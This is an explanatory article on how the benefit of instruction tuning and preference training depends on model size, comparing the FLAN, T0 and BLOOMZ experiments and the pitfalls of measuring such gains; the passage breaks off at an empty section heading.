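# How the gains from instruction tuning and preference training depend on model size

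## Instruction tuning, preference training and how their gains are measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Developers build one in two main phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from the web, books and other sources. In post-training, which is much shorter, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. ChatGPT and similar products run on models that have gone through both phases.

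How much post-training improves a model can depend on the model's size. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) found that training on instructions hurt Google's models of 8 billion parameters and below on new kinds of task and helped those of 68 billion and above. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that training on human preferences made Anthropic's small models worse and its large ones better. Later results have not all matched these, partly because researchers used different training data and scoring methods.

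### Model size and the base model

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 family, eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from filtered web pages, with smaller shares from books and Wikipedia. The family suits experiments on size because the parameter count varies more than a thousandfold while the pretraining data stay the same.

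At each step of pretraining, the training program compares the network's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The procedure does not label continuations as right answers or mistakes. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of this. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush and then ran on into fragments about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, also named Bush but then gave the dates of his presidency and stopped, so a reader would accept only its output as an answer.

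Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) go further in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, arguing that a base model's output need not be an attempt at a correct answer at all. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the errors, so a base model may continue a question with a wrong answer because such text is plausible. This is a problem for any measurement of what post-training adds, because such measurements start from the base model's score.

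The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less clear. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, and according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), its data often include text in the form of instructions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as coding models with such a stage, which runs to hundreds of billions of tokens. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a model needs significantly less instruction tuning later if instruction data make up even about 1% of its training samples. Comparing a current model with its base may therefore understate the total contribution of instruction data.

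### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised training on many tasks, each written as an instruction in ordinary language with a correct answer. Wei and colleagues used 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which worded the instruction in different ways and left gaps for the example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of the sentiment of one. They then used a randomly chosen template to turn each example into an instruction and an answer.

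The model is again trained to predict the next token. In current practice, as Chan and colleagues describe it, the training program joins each instruction and its answer into one sequence, separated by special markers, but computes the prediction error (the loss) only on the answer's tokens. This teaches the model to produce an answer when it receives an instruction.

The loss on the answers also does not measure the model's other existing abilities. If the adjustments that improve the loss damage an ability that the new tasks do not use, training provides no signal to correct the damage. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model loses earlier abilities during new training.

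### Preference training

Preference training uses people's judgments about which of two answers they prefer, which they can give even for the many requests that have no single correct answer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions to some degree.

The first step is to collect comparisons. Crowdworkers for Bai and colleagues talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Labelers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to gather data because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

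Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When the two scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

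In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. People no longer judge each answer at this point, so any flaw in the reward model becomes something the policy can exploit. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

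total reward = r − λ × D_KL(policy ‖ starting model)

D_KL, the KL distance, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength and varies considerably between experiments. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and their KL distances typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a reward point. They thought it might be unnecessary.

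Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not train a separate reward model. It doesn't need one because, under the penalized objective above, the reward can be expressed through the probabilities of the policy and the starting model. For each pair of answers, training uses an ordinary classification loss to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

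Post-training today often includes a further stage, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. Comparing a company's released base model with its released tuned model therefore measures the combined effect of all the training stages between them, and does not show which stage caused a difference.

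### The gain, and three ways it can vary with size

Let S_base(N) be the test score of a base model with N parameters, and S_tuned(N) the score of the same model after tuning. The gain at size N is

G(N) = S_tuned(N) − S_base(N)

and it is negative when tuning has lowered the score. When preference training causes a loss on ordinary benchmarks, researchers speak of an alignment tax, a term that Ouyang and colleagues applied to their own models. Bai and colleagues call an improvement an alignment bonus.

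As N increases, the gain can change sign, so that tuning hurts small models and helps large ones, or the reverse. It can also stay positive and either grow or shrink. People sometimes describe all of these patterns by saying that tuning "depends on scale", but they have very different implications for a developer who works with small models. Tuning still helps a small model if the gain is positive at every size and grows, but it makes the model worse if the gain is negative at small sizes and becomes positive only at larger ones.

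Suppose tuning takes a small model from 40 to 36 points out of 100 and a large one from 55 to 63. The gains are −4 and +8, so the sign changes with size. Suppose instead that the small model goes from 40 to 58 and the large one from 90 to 93. The gain in points is smaller for the large model, 3 rather than 18. But the small model's errors fall from 60 to 42 and the large one's from 10 to 7, a 30% reduction for both, so by that measure size made no difference. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a related correction by dividing the benefit of repeated attempts by the failure rate of a single attempt. On any one test, such rescaling can change whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size, but it can't turn a loss into a gain as long as it preserves the order of scores.

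The measured gain also depends on the starting model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that gains shrank with model size, but measured them from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Its figures therefore cover only the reinforcement learning step, not the gain over the base model as defined in the formula.

### What the score depends on

A task is held-in if the tuning data cover its type, and held-out if the experimenters kept that type for testing. Some researchers had called a task unseen if its particular dataset was absent from training. Wei and colleagues were stricter and removed every dataset of the same type. Before testing on entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they removed all entailment data and also the paraphrase data, which resemble it. This required a separate tuned model for each type of task they tested.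 A gain on held-in tasks may come only from practice on the same kind of problem, which can't explain a gain on held-out tasks. A model can also improve on held-in tasks while getting worse on held-out ones.

Results also vary with the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, without changing the model's parameters. Even in models with no tuning, these examples can help at one size and hurt at another. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that a few-shot, fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20% and raised that of the 175-billion-parameter model by 10%.

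An experimenter has to choose the base model's prompts. Wei and colleagues gave their base model the prompts from the GPT-3 experiments, because it was not suited to natural instructions, and gave the tuned model instructions. This is a reasonable way to get the best performance from each model, but the measured gain then includes any effect of the different prompts.

Experimenters must also choose how to get an answer from the model. For a multiple-choice question, they can take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. But Wei and colleagues point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which lowers the probability of the exact word "yes". They therefore listed the permitted options in the prompt. Alternatively, experimenters can grade text that the model generates, which also tests whether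 it can put the answer in the expected form. Both methods can bias comparisons between base and tuned models. Base models tend to ramble, and Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs, so all the valid responses in a rigidly formatted test may be unlikely.

How generated text is graded can affect scores as much as the training does. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) scored the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on the Math-500 problems with two grading programs. The tuned version scored 10.8 points below the base version with one program and 0.8 points below it with the other.

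Finally, a score depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and researchers also call it coverage. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

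pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, it is 3/6, so pass@2 is 50%. Averaging over all problems gives the score. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the programming model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

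Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it matters most to a user who will see a single answer. Pass@k with a large k shows which problems the model can solve given many attempts and something, such as a set of software tests, to pick out the correct one. Tuning can raise the first and lower the second, as Oh and colleagues found for one model on one set of tasks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the tuned version of Google's Gemma-4 31B did better than the base model with one attempt, but with 128 attempts the base model solved over 85% of the tasks and the tuned one 56%. The base model had the help of a simple system prompt and more lenient parsing of its commands.

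An apparent effect of model size may therefore come from the prompt, the grader or the number of attempts. The question for the experiments is when and why the same training really helps a model of one size but hurts a model of another.

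## FLAN in 2021: harm at 8 billion parameters, benefit at 68 billion

FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) is a Google model with 137 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues produced by instruction tuning. They wanted to fix a weakness of large base models such as GPT-3, which did much better on some kinds of task when the prompt contained worked examples than when it contained only the question. They thought that training a model on many tasks written as instructions might let it handle new kinds of task without examples. The comparison of model sizes was a follow-up to this main experiment, reported in one graph and a paragraph of discussion.

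### How Google trained the models

The base model, LaMDA-PT, is a decoder-only transformer like GPT-3, which reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. Its pretraining data came from web pages (some containing computer code), dialogue and Wikipedia, and about 10% of the text was not in English. Wei and colleagues considered these data less clean than GPT-3's, so they expected the base model to score slightly lower.

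They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. The datasets differed enormously in size: some translation sets had more than ten million examples, while CommitmentBank, a test of entailment, had 250. To keep the big ones from dominating, the team used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and drew from dataset i with frequency

w_i = min(n_i, 3000) / Σ_j min(n_j, 3000)

where n_i is the number of examples in dataset i. A dataset of 30,000 examples therefore came up no more often than one of 3,000, and twelve times as often as one of 250.

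Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 246 million tokens in total. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was 0.00003.

At 137 billion parameters, the tuned model outperformed zero-shot prompting of the base model on 21 of 25 tasks, according to Google's public announcement, *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021). The table gives scores on some of the task types later used in the size comparison. FLAN's scores are averages over several wordings of the instruction, and all the tasks were held out.

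| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 (entailment) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| CoPA (causes and effects) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
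| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.0 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| StoryCloze (ending a story) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

The gains are very uneven, and some of the largest probably have little to do with new knowledge or better reasoning. On TriviaQA, tuning raised the zero-shot score by almost 37 points, but giving the base model a few worked examples raised its score about as much. The base model evidently had many of the answers and needed to be shown what kind of output to give. On ARC-Challenge and StoryCloze, by contrast, FLAN also scored much higher than the base model did with examples.

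A further experiment suggests that FLAN's results at this size depended on the instructions themselves, not only on practice with many tasks. Wei and colleagues trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs preceded only by the name of the task and dataset. They then tested both with ordinary instructions on four held-out types of task. The first version averaged 37.3 and the second 46.6, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

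### The size comparison

For the comparison, Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They held out three clusters of tasks at once: entailment, commonsense reasoning, and closed-book question answering, which means answering factual questions without a passage to consult. They also left out paraphrase detection and a cluster that combined reading comprehension with common sense, because these were too similar to the held-out clusters. That left seven clusters for training, with about 40 tasks.

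On the kinds of tasks used in training, the tuned models beat the untuned ones by a large margin at every size. The team used this result to check that the training had worked. It also rules out the simplest explanation for the harm at 8 billion parameters, that small models cannot learn from instruction data.

Tuning substantially improved the 68-billion and 137-billion models on the held-out tasks but lowered the scores of the three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The paper plots the scores on a graph without printed values. Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, put the average improvement in the two large models at about 15 percentage points.

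### The capacity explanation

Wei and colleagues offered one potential explanation for why instruction tuning made small models worse on new tasks. Learning about 40 tasks might fill a small model's whole capacity. A large model would use only part of its capacity for those tasks and would also learn from them how to follow instructions in general, a skill it could apply to new tasks with its remaining capacity.

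This explanation fits both halves of the result, since small models improved on the tasks they were trained on and got worse at everything else. But the team did not measure capacity or test the idea in any other way. One test would be to train small models on fewer tasks, which should reduce the damage if the explanation is right. The team varied the number of task clusters from one to seven for the large model and found that its scores on held-out tasks mostly rose with each added cluster, without levelling off. They reported no such experiment for the small models. A later Google project, the Flan Collection, varied the number of tasks at several model sizes.

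Bosma and Wei gave a shorter version of this explanation in the announcement, suggesting that models that are too small may lack the parameters "to perform a large number of tasks". On its own, this is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which even the smallest model improved greatly on the tasks it had trained on. The paper's explanation is more plausible because it concerns how learning those tasks affects the rest of the model.

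Even that version is difficult to take literally for the 8-billion model. It had about 33 parameters for every token of tuning text, so it's not clear why 40 tasks would have used up its capacity. But pretraining had already fitted those parameters to a very large amount of text, and the new tasks may have overwritten some of what they encoded. That would be catastrophic forgetting rather than a shortage of capacity, and the remedy could be different. Adding capacity requires a larger model, but a developer could try to reduce forgetting in a small one by training it more gently or mixing in other data.

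Small models might also do worse on new tasks because they mistake them for familiar ones. Even at 137 billion parameters, FLAN sometimes did this. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which the model was told to answer a question in Danish and instead translated the question into Danish. If small models make this kind of mistake more often, tuning could lower their scores on held-out tasks without destroying any ability. We can't tell from the average scores in the graph whether this, forgetting, or a lack of spare capacity is the cause.

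### What the design leaves open

The FLAN comparison covered only five model sizes, with none between 8 billion parameters, the largest size that tuning harmed, and 68 billion, the smallest that it helped. Tuning could start to help anywhere in that range. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists a Google model within it, a LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters, which the FLAN comparison did not include.

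Their list also shows that these models, unlike those in the GPT-3 family, differed in more than size. The 8.6-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion model on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. (The FLAN paper gives their sizes as 8, 68 and 137 billion.) The models that gained from tuning were both larger and pretrained on more tokens, and either difference could have contributed. Pretraining the 68-billion model took about 18 times as much computation as pretraining the 8-billion model.

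Wei and colleagues state that they fine-tuned all models, by contrast, for the same number of steps, with the same batch size and learning rate, and they describe no search for settings that suited each size. Using the same settings keeps the comparison simple, but fewer steps or a different learning rate might have preserved more of the 8-billion-parameter model's original abilities. The result is therefore solid evidence that this training harmed these small models, but much weaker evidence that instruction tuning must harm any model of 8 billion parameters.

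The prompts also complicate the comparison, because the untuned models received GPT-3's prompts and the tuned models received instructions. For an entailment problem, the GPT-3 prompt gives the two statements and ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:", whereas a FLAN prompt asks directly whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the base model instructions. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat", and it scored close to zero on most tasks that required it to write text.

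Still, the two prompts need not be equally hard for a small model. A small tuned model had to interpret an unfamiliar instruction before it could apply its abilities to the task, while its untuned counterpart did not. Testing the tuned models on the GPT-3 prompts as well would have shown how much of the loss came from this difference. If they had matched the untuned models' scores, that would have indicated that tuning left the underlying abilities intact. However, the team did not adapt the GPT-3 prompts to LaMDA-PT, so the untuned scores may be somewhat too low at every size. Better prompts would have increased the measured harm to small models.

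The benefit of instruction tuning also depends on the held-out task. Even at 137 billion parameters, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks in commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to). Wei and colleagues argue that many of these tasks amount to continuing a text, which a base model already does, so an instruction adds little. On five of the seven, adding a list of the permitted answers to the prompt lowered FLAN's score.

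Commonsense reasoning was one of the three task clusters in the size comparison. Wei and colleagues name four datasets for it, and tuning clearly helped the 137-billion-parameter model on only one of them, StoryCloze. The model's scores on CoPA, HellaSwag and PiQA each changed by 0.6 points.

These tasks may account for a good part of the harm to small models. On the first round of ANLI, blind guessing scores 33.3 and the untuned 137-billion-parameter model scored 39.6, so the much smaller models probably scored close to chance and had few points to lose. They had more room to fall on PiQA and CoPA, where guessing scores 50 and the large untuned model scored 80 and 90. If the losses were concentrated on tasks like PiQA and CoPA, the graph would show that tuning hurts small models on tasks where it hardly helps a large one, which is a less general result than a failure to follow new instructions.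 The average over all held-out tasks can't show whether this happened.

Finally, the team used only one division of tasks into training and test sets. In their results, the untuned models got worse with size on reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. GPT-3 shows similar declines on some tasks, so Wei and colleagues did not attribute this to a fault in their models. But they wrote that they would ideally have rotated the tasks between training and testing, which would probably have smoothed out the declines. This would also have shown whether the harm to small models depended on which three clusters the team held out.

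### How the result became an "emergent ability"

In their discussion, Wei and colleagues wrote that the benefits of instruction tuning "emerge only with sufficient model scale". Wei, Tay and colleagues, a group that included two of the FLAN paper's main authors, soon gave the word a more technical meaning. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also called a prompting or fine-tuning technique emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough, and instruction tuning was one of their examples.

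The FLAN paper is inconsistent about the size at which instruction tuning starts to help. According to its main text, the method hurts models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helps only at about 100 billion, but its summary table and a later passage give 68 billion. The lower figure matches the experiment, in which the 68-billion-parameter model had already improved.

The same table shows how much such thresholds depend on the task. Another Google team had fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum, which helped with eight-digit addition in models of about 40 million parameters or more. This does not contradict FLAN's result, because the models were tested on the kind of problem they had trained on, but it shows that models far smaller than 8 billion parameters can benefit from fine-tuning.

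Wei, Tay and colleagues also asked whether scoring methods could make an ability seem to appear suddenly. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, small models scored close to chance even though their loss on the correct answers was already improving steadily with size. They did not extend this analysis to instruction tuning, where it would have helped explain why the 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so the loss could have come from small shifts in probability between close options or from a substantial drop in the probability of the right answers.

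*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) still lists instruction following as one of three typical emergent abilities and refers to experiments by Wei's team. Yet there was evidence almost from the start that smaller models could gain too, and the FLAN paper discusses some of it. One group had improved BART, a model roughly a thousand times smaller than FLAN, on unseen tasks by fine-tuning it with instructions and worked examples. Another had trained a 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a decoder-only model like FLAN, to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt, and found that adding instructions increased the benefit. Both groups used worked examples and the FLAN size comparison did not, so neither tested the same conditions.

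A closer counterexample was T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that improved on tasks it had not been trained on, with no examples in the prompt. Wei, Tay and colleagues note that T0 has an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the answer, and that such models typically do better after fine-tuning than decoder-only ones. They conclude that size is not the only factor that can produce an ability, and that better data, architectures or training methods might give smaller models the same ability.

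## T0 and BLOOMZ: small models that gained

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment similar to FLAN's in the same year, but on smaller models, and got a different result. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they trained two versions of T0, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Both did better on new kinds of task than an untuned model, although the smaller one has less than half as many parameters as the largest model that FLAN's tuning had harmed.

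### How the T0 experiment worked

T0 started from T5, a Google encoder-decoder model trained to fill gaps in 1 trillion tokens of web text. The training program removed stretches of text from a passage, and the model had to write the missing pieces from the surrounding text. Filling gaps is unlike answering a question, so Webson and colleagues used T5+LM, a version trained on another 100 billion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction.

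The T0 team collected 62 datasets covering 12 kinds of task and used 39 of them to train the main model. Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions wrote the prompts, an average of about eight for each training dataset. The 11 test datasets came from four kinds of task that the team held out of training: entailment, coreference resolution, choosing the best continuation of a text, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

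T0's separation of training and test tasks was looser than Google's in one respect, because T0 was trained on paraphrase detection, which Wei and colleagues had removed as too close to entailment. Webson and colleagues defended their choice by checking two entailment datasets by hand, where they found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases.

A model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, and its score on each task was the median over several wordings of that task. The table shows these medians for most of the test datasets, with the score expected from guessing in brackets.

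| Test | Untuned, 11 billion | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (50) | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| CoPA (50) | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| CommitmentBank (33) | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| RTE (50) | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| WSC, pronouns (50) | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande, pronouns (50) | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 (33) | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| WiC, word meanings (50) | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
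| HellaSwag (25) | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

The 11-billion-parameter model gained on all 11 datasets. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (Gong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) lists overall averages of 43.0 for the untuned model, 51.0 for the smaller T0 and 60.8 for the larger one. These averages use the mean over prompt wordings instead of the median.

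The T0 paper gives no scores for an untuned 3-billion-parameter model, so the eight-point gain at that size is measured against an untuned 11-billion model. This probably matters little. Guessing on all 11 datasets would average about 41.7, so the untuned 11-billion model was barely above chance, and an untuned 3-billion model is unlikely to have done much better.

The smaller model's gain was also uneven. It improved by 36 points on StoryCloze and by 20 on CoPA, but its median on six of the 11 datasets was within one point of the untuned model's.

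### Two explanations for the difference from FLAN

Webson and colleagues were surprised that Google's 8-billion-parameter model had got worse, and suggested two reasons why theirs had not.

The first was pretraining. FLAN's models are decoder-only and were pretrained only to predict the next token, whereas T5 also has an encoder and was pretrained mainly to fill gaps in text. Earlier research had repeatedly found gap-filling much more effective for pretraining models that developers will later fine-tune. If so, a small T5 might be a better starting point for instruction tuning than a small decoder-only model.

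The second was the prompts. FLAN had ten templates per dataset, slightly more than T0, so the number of prompts can't be the reason. But Webson and colleagues thought T0's prompts were more varied in length and style. One of its prompts for paraphrase detection, for example, is written as if by a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two posts that might ask the same question.

The T0 team tested the effect of using more prompts by training further versions of the 11-billion-parameter model. With one randomly chosen prompt per dataset, the average score over the 11 test datasets rose from 43.0 to 55.9. Training on all the prompts that state a dataset's original task, about 5.7 per dataset, raised the score to 58.5. The full set, which also includes reversed tasks such as writing a question to fit an answer, raised it to 60.8.

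More prompts helped, but a single prompt per dataset already gave almost three quarters of the gain. A lack of prompt variety is therefore unlikely to explain why FLAN's small models lost accuracy. This evidence is indirect, though, because the team ran the experiment at only one model size, and smaller models might depend more on varied wording.

### BLOOMZ: similar tuning for decoder-only models

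A later experiment is relevant to the pretraining explanation. BigScience, the open research project that produced T0, applied the same kind of tuning to BLOOM, a family of decoder-only models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and called the tuned models BLOOMZ. BLOOM's pretraining text covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The tuning data extended T0's collection to the same 46 languages.

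On held-out tasks, tuning raised the average score even at 560 million parameters, and the gap between tuned and untuned models widened with size. BLOOM is the same type of model as the one used in FLAN, so a small model doesn't need an encoder or gap-filling pretraining to gain from this kind of tuning. The team also tried having BLOOM process the input in both directions during tuning, as an encoder does, and found no improvement.

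BigScience also tuned mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, at five sizes from 300 million to 13 billion parameters and called the results mT0. The original mT5 was not suitable for testing without fine-tuning, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the mT0 models gained.

The 560-million-parameter model did not improve on every test. BigScience reports that, with the best prompt in each case, its score rose from 51.0% before tuning to 52.4% after on Winogrande, but fell from 51.5% to 51.0% on the English part of XWinograd, a similar test of pronouns. On the first round of ANLI, the tuned model scored 33.4%, about what guessing would achieve. The improvement in the average must have come from other tests.

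### Why these tests could hardly show harm

Untuned BLOOM also scored close to chance. On Winogrande, the median scores of the six untuned models were all between 48.6% and 51.0%, and the largest model had the lowest. Scores already at chance have little room to fall, so these tests would probably have missed any damage that tuning did to the small models' abilities.

Untuned BLOOM may have been capable of the tasks despite its low scores. GPT-3, a base model almost the same size as the largest BLOOM, scored 70.2% on Winogrande in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had chosen a prompt that suited a base model, while the BLOOMZ team used T0-style prompts.

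Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the ten prompts they had used to test T0 on RTE, and found that its score depended on the prompt. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with OpenAI's own prompt, which was one of the ten. Its median with the other nine was 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Instruction prompts can be especially hard for a decoder-only model to handle. It has no separate encoder for the input, so it must infer from a single stream of text where the request ends. BigScience warns that even BLOOMZ, when asked to translate a French sentence with no final full stop, may continue the French sentence instead of translating it.

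Differences in how the untuned models were prompted could account for part of the disagreement with FLAN. Wei and colleagues gave their untuned models GPT-3's prompts and their tuned models instructions, while Webson and colleagues gave both the same instructions. Suppose a small untuned model scores 60 with a well-suited prompt and 50, which is chance, with an instruction, and tuning raises its score on the instruction to 55. FLAN's method would show a loss of five points, and T0's a gain of five. Both results are legitimate, but FLAN's is more relevant to a developer who can choose the prompt, and T0's to one whose users will write instructions.

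Prompts probably don't fully explain T5+LM's low scores. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, T5+LM was right 6.2% of the time and a GPT-3 model of similar size was right 72.5% of the time, both without any added prompt. GPT-3's score is somewhat inflated because its pretraining data contained many of the test passages.

Unsuitable prompts can lower the scores of tuned models too. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts for HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, the median score of the larger T0 rose from 33.7 to 57.9.

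### Programming: a loss in the largest model

Possible harm from tuning is easier to see on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes a Python function from its description, because untuned BLOOM's scores on it rose steadily with size. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt (pass@1) and with 100 attempts (pass@100).

| Parameters | Pass@1, untuned | Pass@1, tuned | Pass@100, untuned | Pass@100, tuned |
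|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.5 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| 3 billion | 6.5 | 6.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| 7.1 billion | 7.7 | 8.1 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| 176 billion | 15.5 | 12.1 | 55.5 | 48.4 |

This is nearly the reverse of FLAN's pattern. With 100 attempts, the three smallest models gained 2 to 3.5 points, the next two lost 1 to 2, and the largest lost 7. The tuning data included code, so this kind of task was not entirely new. A version of the 176-billion-parameter model tuned on T0's original collection, which has no code, did much worse, solving only 6.1% of the problems with one attempt.

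The BLOOMZ team traced the losses to short answers in the tuning data, most of which were single sentences. On HumanEval problems, the untuned model wrote an average of 247 characters and the tuned model 144. During a tuning run of the 7.1-billion-parameter model, scores on translation and summarization jumped and then fell, while accuracy on language-understanding tasks kept rising.

At least part of the damage came from models ending their output too early. After 13 billion tokens of tuning, a 7.1-billion-parameter model scored zero on translating long documents between English and French, as measured by BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. When the team prevented the model from stopping before 768 tokens, its score rose to 9, which is still poor, but the model had evidently kept some ability to translate. They did not report a similar check on HumanEval,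 so it's unclear how much of the largest model's loss there had the same cause.

### Training length

The experiments also differed greatly in how long they tuned their models. FLAN's tuning used about 246 million tokens. The BLOOM run used 13 billion, but the team took its final models from earlier in the run, when their validation scores were best. Those models had been tuned on 0.5 billion to 8.4 billion tokens, or 2 to 34 times FLAN's total. The smallest model, with 560 million parameters, used 3.67 billion tokens, about 15 times FLAN's total.

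T0's tuning was longer still. Webson and colleagues report 250 billion tokens and 270 hours of computing for all their runs, and 27 hours for a single run of T0. That implies about 25 billion tokens per T0 run, roughly 100 times FLAN's total. T0's learning rate was also more than 30 times FLAN's, although learning rates are not strictly comparable between such different models.

If catastrophic forgetting made FLAN's small models worse, longer and more forceful training should do more damage. T0 and BLOOMZ show no sign of this on language-understanding tasks, although their low starting scores would have hidden much of it. FLAN's small models may instead have trained for too short a time, learning to handle the familiar tasks but not yet to follow new instructions. No team in these experiments tuned one of those models for longer, so this explanation is untested.

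The models also differed in how much pretraining they had. T5+LM was pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model. However, Gong and colleagues pretrained a T5-like model with 226 million parameters on only 131 billion tokens, almost exactly as many as that FLAN model, and it still did better than chance after T0's tuning. Short pretraining alone therefore does not seem to prevent a small model from learning to handle new tasks.

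### Models below one billion parameters

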